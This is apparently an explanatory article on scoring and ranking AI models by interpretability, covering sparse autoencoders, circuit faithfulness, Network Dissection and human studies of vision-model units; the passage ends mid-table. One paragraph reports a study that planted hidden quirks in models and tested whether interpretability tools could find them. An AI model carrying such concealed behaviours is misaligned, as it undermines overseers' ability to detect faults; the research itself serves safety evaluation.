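# Ranking and selecting AI models by interpretability scores

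## What it means to score a model's interpretability

Interpretability research studies what a trained AI model has learned and how it reaches its outputs. Engineers design the training procedure, but the network learns its internal workings from data, so researchers have to examine the trained model to find out what they are. Some of their results are numbers, such as how many internal parts a person can name, how small a piece of the network can do a given task, or how easily a reader can follow the model's written reasoning. An interpretability score is any number that researchers offer as a measure of how well people, or an AI standing in for them, can understand a model's internals or reasoning.

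Suppose a developer has two finished models of equal accuracy. Researchers examine a sample of internal parts in each, and can name 60% of them in one model and 40% in the other. Should that count in favour of the first model? It's tempting to say yes, since accuracy is a tie and the readable model seems the better one to own. But the 60 and the 40 come out of a long measuring procedure with many settings, and it isn't obvious what a nameable part is worth. (Choosing between finished models by a score is also a different act from training a model to raise it.)

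### Neurons, features and circuits

A neural network does arithmetic on long lists of numbers. A neuron is one position in such a list, and its activation is the number it holds for a particular input. A neuron "fires" when that number is high. Many neurons fire on unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports a neuron in a small language model that fired on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, a mix that no sensible name covers.

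A feature is a direction in activation space, a fixed mixture of neurons, that responds to one describable property of the input. The same model had a feature for Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13% of the tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads), but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. The mixture gave noticeable weight to 27 neurons. The neuron whose activity was closest to the feature's responded to various non-English languages, so anyone examining the model one neuron at a time would have missed the Arabic feature.

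The usual explanation for neurons that mix several features is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has neurons. For example, Arabic and Korean rarely appear in the same sentence, so they can share neurons without much confusion. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, caution that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, and that mixed neurons can arise without it. Bricken and colleagues imagine a single on/off neuron and four equally common contexts, each with its own correct next word. If the neuron fires in only one context, the average loss (the penalty that training tries to reduce) is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires in two, the loss drops to ln 2, about 0.69, so training would favour the mixed neuron even though nothing is in superposition.

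A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to undo the mixing. Its encoder turns the model's activations into a longer list of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the activations as a weighted sum:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here x is the list of activations, each d is the direction of one feature, each f is that feature's strength on this input, and b is a constant. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt activations. In the classic design, it also penalises the total of the strengths, which makes them sparse by pushing most of them to zero. The dictionary size is the number of directions. For a layer of 512 neurons, Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, so a raw count of features depends on a size the researcher picked.

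Nobody can read that many features by hand, so language models do it. One model looks at passages where a feature fires and writes an explanation, such as "text in Arabic script". A model then uses the explanation to predict where the feature will fire in new passages, and the automated explanation score measures how well it does. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) defines the score as the share of correct predictions, so a feature scores 0.9 if the model correctly predicts whether it fires in 18 of 20 passages. Researchers call this sorting of whole passages "detection". In "simulation", the model predicts the feature's activation on every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real values.

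Neurons and features are parts. A circuit is the part of a network that is enough to perform a given task when the rest is switched off. A favourite example is the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which a language model should finish with "Mary". Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, switch off everything outside a candidate circuit by overwriting it with values from an altered sentence, then compute the circuit's faithfulness:

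faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full network) − m(nothing))

where m measures how far the output leans towards one answer over the other. If m is 4 for the full network, 0 with everything switched off and 3.6 for the circuit, faithfulness is 0.9. A network that can reach 0.9 with a hundred connections looks easier to study than one that needs ten thousand.

### Three uses for the same number

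The developer may care about the 60% because someone has to work with the model and wants to understand it. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx et al., 2026) directly measured how well people understood the features of six image models. Participants saw what activates a feature, then either clicked where it would activate in a new picture or described it in words. A score for this purpose only has to measure understanding, and it can do that well without giving the developer any other information.

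The developer might instead treat the number as a stand-in for capability, on the assumption that a model with clean internal concepts has learned its subject, while one with muddled concepts has picked up shortcuts. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) describes a competition with a related goal, using interpretability to assess whether models that succeed on most complex reasoning tasks do so robustly. That is a more careful aim than inferring capability from a count of nameable features, which the evidence so far does not support. In Colin and colleagues' six models, the rank correlations between interpretability and accuracy ran from −0.48 to −0.60 for image classification and from −0.54 to −0.77 for segmentation (outlining the objects in a picture). On a third test they were close to zero. None was statistically significant, and Colin and colleagues conclude that interpretability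 and capability are unrelated. That is a strong conclusion to draw from six models, because with so few a correlation has to reach about 0.8 to be significant. Still, these results give no sign that more interpretable models are more capable.

Interpretability scores matter most for safety. Barez and colleagues give the basic case for looking inside a model: behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present, but they can't verify that it is absent. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that interpretability could itself become a form of model evaluation, though it finds that none of four common families of methods yet meets all three standards of falsifiability, reproducibility and predictability.

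*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) used seven training methods to plant quirks in two base models, producing 61 models, then tried to interpret them with four techniques that look inside the network. Even among models that showed their quirk equally often, the results varied widely with the training method, and a ranking of training methods on one quirk or base model rarely held on another. So when a developer finds a fault in one model but not in another, both may have the fault, and the difference in results may come from how they were trained.

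### Ranking methods is a different exercise

Most interpretability benchmarks rank tools on a fixed set of models, rather than ranking the models. *MIB* uses four tasks and five models to test which technique best finds circuits or best locates a concept inside the network. Methods that estimate which connections matter (attribution) or learn them (mask optimisation) did best at finding circuits. A supervised method was best at locating concepts, and SAE features did no better than plain neurons. *SAEBench* (2025) similarly compares SAEs. Results like these help a researcher choose a tool, but they don't show which model is easier to understand.

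The two exercises are easy to confuse because a results table with methods as rows and models as columns allows both comparisons. Scores in a column all come from the same model, but scores in a row come from models that differ in nearly every way, including whether they can do the task. GPT-2 Small, an old and small language model, completes 92% of the "Mary and John" sentences correctly but gets only 6% of *MIB*'s multiple-choice questions right, so it has no multiple-choice skill for a circuit to explain. The larger Llama-3.1 8B scores 71% and 92% on the same two tasks.

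Some researchers compare interpretability only among models of the same kind. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa et al. (2026) compare linear models by their number of non-zero coefficients and decision trees by their number of nodes, and they do not convert one count into the other. This is sensible, but it doesn't help a developer choose between two models with different architectures.

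### Five inputs, one output

It helps to write the score out as a function:

score = f(model, method, data, explainer, threshold)

The method is the measuring technique, such as a particular SAE. The data are the texts or images that the researchers run through the model. The explainer is the person or AI that interprets the units, and the threshold is the cut-off for counting a unit as named or a circuit as good enough. The gap between 60 and 40 can come from any of the five inputs, although the developer wants to credit it to the model.

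van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how much some of these inputs matter for automated explanation scores. They varied the text collection, the random draw of passages from it, the explaining model and the wording of the explanations, and compared the effect with that of switching between SAE designs. On both language models and all four kinds of score, the measuring choices together accounted for more of the variance than the SAE design did. For simulation scores on the smaller model, the draw of passages alone accounted for 59% and the design for less than 7%. Cut-offs mattered too: a rule that every feature must have ten activating examples removed 51% of the features on the larger model.

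Rankings of individual features were the least reliable. On most of the scores, the ten best features from one draw overlapped with the ten best from another about as much as they would by chance. A ranking of models would use averages, which were steadier. Mean detection scores on the smaller model stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four text collections, but mean simulation scores ranged from 0.567 to 0.705 with the model and the SAE unchanged. The experiment compared SAE designs within each model, so its percentages don't transfer directly to comparisons between models. Still, a gap of 0.1 between two models' simulation scores would mean little if their researchers had used different texts.

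Holding the last four inputs fixed is only a partial remedy, because a method can suit one model better than another. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, compared three chest X-ray classifiers with nearly identical, near-perfect performance. They scored each model by how much the image regions highlighted by a heat-map method overlapped before and after fine-tuning, a late round of training. Under LayerCAM, InceptionV3 scored 0.777 and DenseNet201 scored 0.699. Under Grad-CAM++, with the same images and cut-off, InceptionV3 scored 0.643 and DenseNet201 scored 0.690. ResNet50V2 came last under both methods, so the rankings aren't pure noise, but which model came first depended on the method.

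### What a fair ranking needs

The developer can compare the 60 and the 40 only if both models are scored on the same kind of unit and on a common scale, each model has a null baseline, the method fits both equally well, and there is evidence that the score tracks something worth having.

The unit being scored can be a neuron, a channel (a group of neurons that apply one filter across an image), an SAE feature or a weight. The choice of unit can affect the score more than anything else does. A blinded human rater scored neurons and features from Bricken and colleagues' small language model on a scale where anything above 8 was quite interpretable. The median score was 0 for neurons and 12 for features, even though both came from the same network. Researchers haven't settled which unit is right. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) finds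 that neurons in a transformer's MLP layers (the blocks that process each token separately) are as sparse a basis as SAE features. A ranking can probably use either unit, provided it uses the same one for both models.

Scores share a common scale if a given number always represents the same degree of understanding. Simulation and detection scores don't, because chance is 0 for simulation and 0.5 for detection, so a score of 0.6 is well above chance on the first and barely above it on the second. The same problem arises within a single test. If a feature fires over most of a picture, a careless click will often land on it, so Colin and colleagues rescale the scores so that a click at the feature's average activation gets exactly 0.5.

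A null baseline is the score that the same test procedure gives when there is nothing learned, or nothing informative, to find. It is needed because chance performance isn't always what the test's designer expects. Colin and colleagues reran an older test in which people choose which of two pictures activates a unit, but replaced the helpful example pictures with nearly uninformative ones. People should have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% on ResNet-50 and 53.6% on ViT-B/32 because the remaining examples still let them rule out wrong answers. ResNet-50 was ahead in the original study, 83% to 80%, but when each model is measured from its own baseline, ViT-B/32 is ahead, 27 points to 23.

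For language models, the null baseline can be a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on such networks and in many settings got explanation scores close to those of trained models. A random network still passes along which word it received, so the SAE finds features for single words, which are very easy to explain. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in small models than in large ones, so a baseline from one model can't be assumed to hold for another. Some other scores separate the two better. *SAEBench* reports that SAEs on a trained model clearly beat those on a random one on most of its measures. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) adds two checks that need less compute,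 an SAE with random directions and a shuffle in which each feature is paired with another feature's explanation.

Method bias is a difference in scores caused by how well the method suits each architecture. It is harder to rule out than a missing baseline, but comparing how well the method reconstructs each model's activity gives a clue. The 4,096 features that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely recovered 79% of what the layer contributes to the model's predictions, and their largest dictionary recovered 94.5%. If the developer's SAE recovers 95% in one model and 79% in the other, the percentages of named features describe different shares of the two networks, and the interesting behaviour could be in the unnamed remainder.

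Even if all of this is in order, the score could still be worthless to the developer. A feeling of understanding is not enough. In Colin and colleagues' study, people were most confident about the features of the model DINOv2 but worst at predicting where those features would fire. A more useful measure, suggested by Barez and colleagues, is how much more often people predict a model's behaviour correctly with the explanations than without them. The developer could run that test on both models. If the extra 20 points of named features don't help anyone predict what the model will do, it's hard to see why they should decide the choice.

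## Counting concept detectors in image networks

The first framework for ranking network architectures by interpretability came from image recognition. Researchers had already noticed units in image networks that seemed to respond to one kind of thing, such as table lamps or bicycle wheels. But people had to look at pictures to name each unit, which is slow when a layer has two thousand of them. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) automated the naming, then counted how many different concepts each network's units matched. The networks it ranked are long out of date, but its count had problems that a fair ranking still has to solve.

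### From an activation map to a count

The networks are convolutional, so their units are channels. Each channel's filter produces an activation map, a coarse grid of numbers showing where in the picture the filter responded and how strongly. To find out what a unit responds to, Bau and colleagues needed pictures in which the locations of concepts were already labelled. They merged five labelled collections into one, called Broden, which covers 1,197 concepts: objects, parts of objects, scenes, materials, textures and colours. Most labels apply to single pixels, and a pixel can have several. For example, a black pixel on a cat's leg is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black".

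For each unit, they find the threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the whole of Broden. They enlarge the activation map to the size of the picture and keep the area above the threshold. Then they compare this highlighted area with the labelled pixels for each concept, using a ratio called intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = (pixels in both the highlighted area and the concept) / (pixels in either)

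Both totals include pixels from every picture that has labels of the relevant type. If a unit highlights 1,000 pixels, lamps cover 2,000, and 300 pixels belong to both, the IoU is 300 / 2,700, or about 0.11. A unit counts as a detector if its best IoU is above 0.04, and it gets only the label of its best match. The layer's score is the number of different concepts that have at least one detector, which Bau and colleagues call the number of unique detectors.

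AlexNet, a network from 2012, has 256 units in its last convolutional layer. In *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, Zhou, Bau and Torralba dissected a version trained on Places, a collection of photographs sorted by type of scene. They found that 81 of the 256 units passed as object detectors, covering 40 distinct objects. In slides for a talk on the method, Zhou, Bau and colleagues show some of these units, including unit 79, which matched cars with an IoU of 0.13. Units 144 and 200 both matched mountains, so together they add only one to the score.

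The automatic labels are decent but worse than human ones. Bau and colleagues showed raters 15 pictures per unit, with the most activating regions highlighted, and asked whether a given phrase described most of them. For the units in AlexNet's last layer that people could interpret, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels that other people had written. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. The automatic labels did worse there because Broden has few words for the simple patterns that early units respond to.

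### The ranking

Bau and colleagues compared the last convolutional layer of each network and found the most unique detectors in ResNet, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer version of the work, adds DenseNet in second place. Both papers suggest that deeper networks are more interpretable. Networks trained on Places also generally scored higher than those trained on ImageNet, a collection sorted by main object, perhaps because recognising a kitchen involves recognising several things inside it.

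Parts of this ranking look reliable. When Bau and colleagues retrained AlexNet from different random starting points, the counts were similar, so chance in training doesn't explain the large gaps. Their null baseline, an AlexNet with random weights, came last. The middle of the ranking is less reliable. In their chart of the counts, VGG trained on ImageNet ranks below all three versions of GoogLeNet, so the order of those two architectures depends on the training data.

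### Rotating the units

Counting units makes sense only if single units are special. Earlier researchers had reported that random mixtures of units looked just as meaningful as single units. If they were right, a "lamp unit" would be unremarkable, since almost any direction in activation space would match some concept.

Bau and colleagues tested this by rotating AlexNet's last convolutional layer, which replaces its 256 units with 256 mixtures of them. Take just two units, with activation L for lamps and C for cars. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives two new units:

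(L + C)/√2 and (C − L)/√2

The first new value responds to both lamps and cars, and neither value is a clean detector of anything. But the new values keep all the information, because adding and subtracting them recovers L and C. The same holds for 256 units. If f(x) is the layer's output for picture x and g is the rest of the network, the network computes g(f(x)). A rotation Q turns the layer's output into Qf(x). If the network then applies the reverse rotation, Qᵀ, before g, it computes g(QᵀQf(x)), which equals g(f(x)) for every picture.

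The full rotation cut the number of unique detectors by 80%, and partial rotations cut it by less. This is good evidence against the older view that all directions are equally meaningful, because the count would then have stayed level. Training evidently lines concepts up with single units far more often than chance would, so the labels describe something real about how the network organises information.

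Zhou and colleagues also checked that a network can learn from the rotated layer. They froze AlexNet's lower layers and retrained the upper ones with and without the rotation in between. Accuracy on Places was 51.7% with the rotation and 51.9% without.

The original network and its rotated version give the same answer to every picture, yet the original scores five times as high. The count therefore depends on the basis, the set of directions someone chose to examine, and can't measure what the network is able to compute. The score is useful to someone who plans to inspect units one at a time, but it can badly mislead someone who wants to know whether the network has learned about lamps, because the rotated layer holds exactly as much information about lamps as the original.

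Whether single units are special depends on the architecture. AlexNet uses the ReLU activation function, which sets negative values to zero in each unit separately. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) proves that a change of basis before ReLU has an equivalent change after it only if it reorders the units, rescales them by positive amounts, or both. A rotation that mixes units has no such equivalent. This is a reason to expect single units to be special in a ReLU network.

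They then repeated the rotation on three networks trained on ImageNet. In a standard ResNet-50, the number of detectors fell, as it had in AlexNet. In a modified ResNet-50 without the ReLU at the end of each block, it stayed level. In ConvNeXt, a newer design that also has no activation function at that point, it rose. The two networks without the final ReLU had far fewer detectors than the standard one in any basis they tried.

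This looks like a bias in the method. Network Dissection suits layers that end in a ReLU. In other layers, a low count could mean either that the network has few clean concepts or that it has many in directions that are neither single units nor random mixtures. A ranking that put a standard ResNet-50 above ConvNeXt would therefore partly reflect where the designers placed an activation function.

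### Wide layers and narrow layers

The layers in the ranking also differ in size. AlexNet's last convolutional layer has 256 units and ResNet-152's has 2,048, so ResNet has eight times as many chances to match a concept. The object counts from Zhou and colleagues show how much this matters:

| Network and training data | Units | Object detectors | Distinct objects | Distinct objects per 100 units |
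|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, Places | 256 | 81 (32%) | 40 | 15.6 |
| ResNet-152, Places | 2,048 | 774 (38%) | 84 | 4.1 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 256 | 49 (19%) | 21 | 8.2 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 2,048 | 858 (42%) | 75 | 3.7 |

When trained on Places, ResNet detects about twice as many distinct objects as AlexNet. Its share of units that detect any object is only slightly higher, and its number of distinct objects per unit is about a quarter of AlexNet's. The ranking of training sets can also depend on the measure. ResNet detects more distinct objects when trained on Places, but has more object detectors in total when trained on ImageNet. Zhou and colleagues' longer paper reports the ratio of unique detectors to units for all the architectures, and VGG has the highest. They prefer the number of unique detectors because it better reflects the variety of concepts, though they acknowledge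 that it "might favor large networks".

Dividing by the number of units also biases the comparison. A second mountain detector adds a unit without adding a distinct object, so wide layers score lower almost automatically. A fairer test would draw 256 units at random from ResNet's layer, count the distinct objects they detect, and repeat. The published totals allow a rough estimate for Places. If ResNet's 774 detectors were spread evenly over its 84 objects, a draw of 256 units would cover about 59 objects, compared with AlexNet's 40. The real spread is uneven, which lowers ResNet's figure by an unknown amount. ResNet might still detect more objects than AlexNet, but by much less than two to one.

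Bau and colleagues varied the width of one architecture, AlexNet. They removed its fully connected layers and tripled its last convolutional layer to 768 units. Accuracy dropped by about half a percentage point, but the number of unique detectors rose considerably, so a designer can raise the score without making a better classifier. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 units and to ResNet's 2,048, added few new concepts, which suggests that width isn't the only reason for ResNet's lead.

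### What counts as a detector

Network Dissection can find only concepts that Broden contains. Zhou and colleagues give the corner of a room as an example of something a unit might detect without being counted as a detector. A unit that responds only to the legs of wooden stools could also be missed, because it would overlap too little with "chair". These omissions may affect some networks more than others. Dogs are the most common object among the detectors in networks trained on ImageNet, which has many separate classes for dog breeds. If different units respond to different breeds, a single "dog" label counts them all as one concept. Counts of concepts in language models also depend on the list that researchers start from.

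The 0.04 cut-off is arbitrary and low. When the highlighted area and the concept are the same size, an overlap of less than 8% of each is enough to pass. Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs changed the number of detectors but left the order of the networks stable.

The activation threshold has subtler effects. Because a unit always highlights 0.5% of the positions, its IoU with a colour that covers more than an eighth of all pixels can't reach 0.04, even if every highlighted position is that colour. Zhou and colleagues found that looser thresholds gave more units generic labels such as colours and textures. One unit that matched paintings and another that matched horses were both relabelled "brown". They reasonably chose the tight threshold to bring out specific concepts, but a unit's label therefore depends partly on this setting.

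The word "detector" also overstates what the score shows. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) examined the units with the highest Network Dissection scores for "bus" in three networks. On average, the units responded more to buses than to other things, but not reliably. For one unit, none of the 60 pictures that activated it most belonged to a bus category. Gale and colleagues conclude that such units aren't object detectors.

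*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) gives a more favourable example from VGG-16. One unit had an IoU of only 0.09 with aeroplanes, but a simple threshold on its activation separated aeroplane pictures from others in ImageNet with 85.6% balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on the two groups). The two papers' results conflict less than they seem to, because a unit can carry information about aeroplanes and still respond mostly to other things. Aeroplanes make up two of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so if the unit is right 85.6% of the time on each group, only about one in 85 of the pictures above the threshold shows an aeroplane.

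The later paper also shows that the network uses these units. Removing the four units most important for recognising ski resorts, which matched snow, mountains, houses and trees, cut accuracy on that class from 81.4% to 64.0%, where chance is 50%. Removing the 20 most important cut it to 53.5%, while accuracy over all 365 scene types fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. This is better evidence that the labels matter than any overlap score. But it concerns units within one network, and it doesn't show that a network with more such units is easier to understand.

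### Interpretability and accuracy

The ranking by unique detectors matches the ranking by accuracy, except that GoogLeNet and VGG swap places. Zhou and colleagues' slides give error rates of 4.4% for ResNet, 7.8% for GoogLeNet, 8.5% for VGG and 15.3% for AlexNet. Bau and colleagues looked for a link more directly by training a simple classifier on the last-layer activations of many networks to recognise human actions. They found that networks with more distinct object detectors tended to do better.

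That correlation is weaker evidence than it sounds, because much of it could come from one difference in training. The networks trained on human labels form a cluster that mostly did well on both measures, while those trained without such labels, for instance by colouring greyscale images, form another that mostly did badly on both. The correlation also does not hold among the top networks. The ResNet trained on ImageNet was the most accurate on the action task, but it has detectors for fewer objects than the ResNet trained on Places.

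Bau and colleagues conclude that interpretability is neither necessary for accuracy nor an inevitable result of it, and that researchers have to measure it separately. Their main evidence is the rotation experiment. They also found a similar effect in ordinary training, where adding batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales activations to speed up training, raised AlexNet's accuracy from 50.0% to 50.5% but sharply reduced its number of unique detectors. They suspect that the technique makes it easier for the network to rotate its units during training. If so, the lower count again reflects a change of basis and is weak evidence of which concepts the network learned. Neither paper tested whether people found the networks with higher counts easier to understand, but later researchers did.

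## Asking people which vision model is easier to understand

A count like Network Dissection's measures how well units match a list of labels, not whether people can tell what the units do. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested with people whether single units had become easier to understand as image models grew. This seemed possible because a larger model has more units, so it may have less need to mix several features in one, and because earlier work had found that models trained on more data make decisions more like people's.

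### Choosing between two pictures

Zimmermann and colleagues picked nine models, from GoogLeNet with 6.8 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million. Two were vision transformers (ViTs), which cut a picture into square patches and process them much as a language model processes words. Some models differed mainly in their training. For example, one ResNet-50 was trained on about a million ImageNet pictures, and another on 400 million captioned pictures, using a method called CLIP. The researchers drew 84 units at random from each model, and their full data set covers 767 units.

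In each trial, a participant sees nine pictures that activate a unit strongly and nine that activate it weakly. Between them are two new pictures, one from each extreme, and the participant picks the one they think activates the unit more. The score is the share of correct answers, so guessing should give 50%. Thirty people judged each unit. The experiment collected 133,310 responses, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks.

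All nine models scored about 80%, and most of the differences between them were not statistically significant. Zimmermann and colleagues had decided that a gap of ten percentage points would matter in practice, and they found no gap that large. The models' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60% to 85%, with no visible relation to these scores. ConvNeXt and the ViTs scored slightly lower than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old.

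The result depends partly on how the researchers explain a unit. They repeated the test on seven models with synthetic pictures that a program generated to activate a unit as strongly as possible. Scores fell for every model, and more accurate models tended to do worse. A version of ResNet-50 trained to resist deliberately misleading changes to its input now beat every model except GoogLeNet. Because the program was developed mostly on GoogLeNet, Zimmermann and colleagues tuned its main settings separately for each unit to avoid favouring that model. They left out the ViTs because there was no sound way to generate pictures for them.

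An 80% score is also less impressive than it sounds. For two of the models, the researchers made the test slightly harder by taking the new pictures from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations instead of the very top. Accuracy fell sharply, and with synthetic explanations it fell almost to chance. The units that people understood best in the easier version weren't reliably the ones they understood best in the harder version. The main score therefore measures whether people can recognise a unit's most extreme behaviour, which is a small part of what it does.

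### How the baseline changes the ranking

Colin and colleagues reran this test with nearly uninformative examples to find out how well people can do by elimination. In one of the test's trials, the weakly activating pictures make it obvious that the unit doesn't detect corn, so a participant can rule out the new picture of corn without knowing what the unit responds to.

The uninformative pictures came from the middle of each unit's range, at rank 25,000 out of 50,000. Sixty-two people did this version for ResNet-50 and 46 for ViT-B/32, with 40 trials each. The 95% confidence interval for their accuracy was 58.1% to 62.0% for ResNet-50 and 51.3% to 55.9% for ViT-B/32.

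| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the original test | 83% | 80% |
| Accuracy with uninformative pictures | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Points above that baseline | 23 | 26.4 |
| Share of the room above the baseline | 57.5% | 56.9% |

Colin and colleagues subtract the baseline, which reverses the ranking. The last row is a different correction, which they don't make. Suppose people truly understand the unit in a share k of the trials and always get those right, while in the rest they fall back on elimination and succeed at the baseline rate b. Then:

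accuracy = k + (1 − k)b, so k = (accuracy − b) / (1 − b)

This gives 23/40, or 0.575, for ResNet-50 and 26.4/46.4, or 0.569, for ViT-B/32. The two models are now practically tied, with ResNet-50 ahead by 0.006.

Subtraction favours ViT-B/32 because its baseline leaves more room for improvement. If people understood every unit perfectly, ResNet-50 would gain 40 points and ViT-B/32 would gain 46.4. Division removes that advantage, but it assumes that people either understand a unit fully or not at all. If each baseline moves within its confidence interval, k ranges from about 0.55 to 0.59 for both models. Colin and colleagues are right that the raw scores aren't comparable, but the data don't show which of the two models is easier to understand.

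### Replacing the participants with a program

Nine models had cost about $12,000 to test. In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, gave the same two-picture test to a program. It uses DreamSim, a model that estimates how similar two pictures look to people. Call the right answer q⁺, the wrong answer q⁻, the strongly activating examples E⁺ and the weakly activating ones E⁻, and let s be the average similarity between a picture and a set of examples. After a little rearranging, the program's estimated chance of answering correctly rises with:

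[s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁺)] + [s(q⁻, E⁻) − s(q⁺, E⁻)]

The left bracket is large when the right answer looks more like the strong examples than the wrong answer does. The right bracket uses only the weak examples, which amounts to ruling out the corn. If the strong examples carried no information, the right bracket could still raise the score above 50%, so the program probably has the same baseline problem as the people it replaces.

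The program imitates those people well, and its average scores for the models correlate at 0.98 with the human ones. For single units the correlation is 0.80, about as high as it could be given the noise in the human answers. Zimmermann and colleagues also used the program to pick the 42 easiest and 42 hardest untested units in each of two models, then ran the test on 236 people. They found the easy units easier than randomly chosen ones, and the hard units harder.

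The researchers could then score more than 70 million units in 835 models. The models' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet the highest. That spread of about 11 points is barely more than the gap that the 2023 study considered large enough to matter. Most of the difference comes from the worst units. The best units score about 0.95 in nearly every model, but some of the low-ranked models have a cluster of units that score close to chance. Developers would probably learn more from the share of these unreadable units than from the average.

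With so many models, interpretability scores did correlate with classification accuracy, but negatively, at between −0.5 and −0.6. A similar pattern appeared within a single training run of a ResNet-50. The untrained network already scored above chance, apparently because its units respond strongly to colour. The score jumped to about 0.93 after one pass through the training data, then declined over the other 99 passes while accuracy rose. Zimmermann and colleagues suspect that the network first learns simple detectors for colours and shapes, then replaces them with complex ones that are harder to read. If so, the score measures readability accurately but is an awkward goal, since it peaked when the network had barely begun to learn.

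*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) found much larger differences between models. One of its measures, clarity, takes the picture fragments that most activate a neuron, converts each to a vector with a model such as CLIP, and averages the similarity between all pairs. A neuron whose fragments all show zebra stripes gets a high score. Another measure, polysemanticity, sorts the fragments into two groups and checks how different the groups are. In user studies with more than 218 participants, the measures for single neurons and concepts had correlations above 0.74 with people's judgements.

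On these measures, interpretability "differs strongly" between common pre-trained models, and ResNets are clearer than ViTs. The comparison may be unfair to ViTs. Dreyer and colleagues' method for cutting out the relevant fragment of each picture didn't yet work on ViTs, so they used a rougher one for those models, which could leave in more background and lower the clarity score. Dreyer and colleagues also point out that ResNets use ReLU and ViTs often don't, which matters for any score based on single neurons, as the rotation experiments on Network Dissection found.

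Dreyer and colleagues' results also conflict with the 2024 study on accuracy. ResNet50v2 has the same basic design as ResNet50 but was trained more extensively. It is more accurate, and its neurons were clearer. The choice of layers could explain part of the conflict, since Dreyer and colleagues scored only the second-to-last layer while the 2024 study averaged over nearly all layers. The definition of clarity could matter too. ResNet50 has a neuron for mop-like textures, which it uses to recognise both mops and the Komondor, a dog with a mop-like coat. ResNet50v2 has a separate concept for the dog. Pictures of one breed resemble each other more than a mixture of dogs and mops does, so the specialised neuron should get the higher clarity score, even though a person might understand "mop-like" perfectly well.

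### Pointing and describing

Colin and colleagues wanted a test that people couldn't pass by elimination, and they scored SAE features instead of single neurons. They compared six vision transformers. Two of them, the small ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, are supervised, which means they learned from pictures with category labels. The other four are foundation models the same size as ViT-B. Developers train foundation models on broad data and then adapt them to many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from pictures alone, while CLIP and SigLIP learned from pictures with text.

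The researchers trained an SAE on the last layer of each model, allowing 38 active features per patch. They then took one picture from each of 559 broad categories and selected the three features that contributed most to each model's classification of it. This gave 1,677 trials per model, using features the model relies on rather than a random sample. Because some features came up repeatedly, the number of different features ranged from 545 in CLIP to 1,305 in ViT-B. A pilot had suggested that testing many features once gives a steadier average than testing a few many times.

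Participants saw a synthetic picture, nine natural pictures that activate the feature, and heat maps showing where the feature is active in them. They then either clicked on a new picture (the pointing task) or wrote a short description and rated their confidence from 1 to 5 (the describing task). The analysis uses about 13,400 responses from the 377 people who passed the quality checks.

To score a click, Colin and colleagues find the share p of the picture's pixels where the feature is no more active than at the clicked point. They compute the same share for the feature's average activation and call it m. The score is:

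0.5 × p/m if p is below m, and 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m)/(1 − m) otherwise

If a feature fires in one small area, so that 80% of the pixels are below its average, a click at p = 0.9 scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1/0.2 = 0.75. For a more diffuse feature, with half of the pixels below its average, the same p would score 0.9.

Colin and colleagues say that this fixes chance at 0.5, but 0.5 is only the score for a click at the average activation. A random click on the concentrated feature lands below the average 80% of the time, scoring 0.25 on average, and above it 20% of the time, scoring 0.75 on average. Its expected score is therefore 0.35, compared with 0.5 for the diffuse feature. So chance still differs between features, though the difference penalises the concentrated ones. People also don't click at random. Shown a dog in a field, most would probably click on the dog whatever the examples were. The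 obvious check is to repeat the pointing task with uninformative examples, as Colin and colleagues did for the older test, but they don't report doing this.

The plausibility score uses CLIP to measure how well a description matches the picture fragments that activate the feature, and its chance level is 0.19. The agreement score measures how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature are. The table gives each model's scores, with pointing scores multiplied by 100.

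| Model | Training | Pointing | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Supervised | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S | Supervised | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
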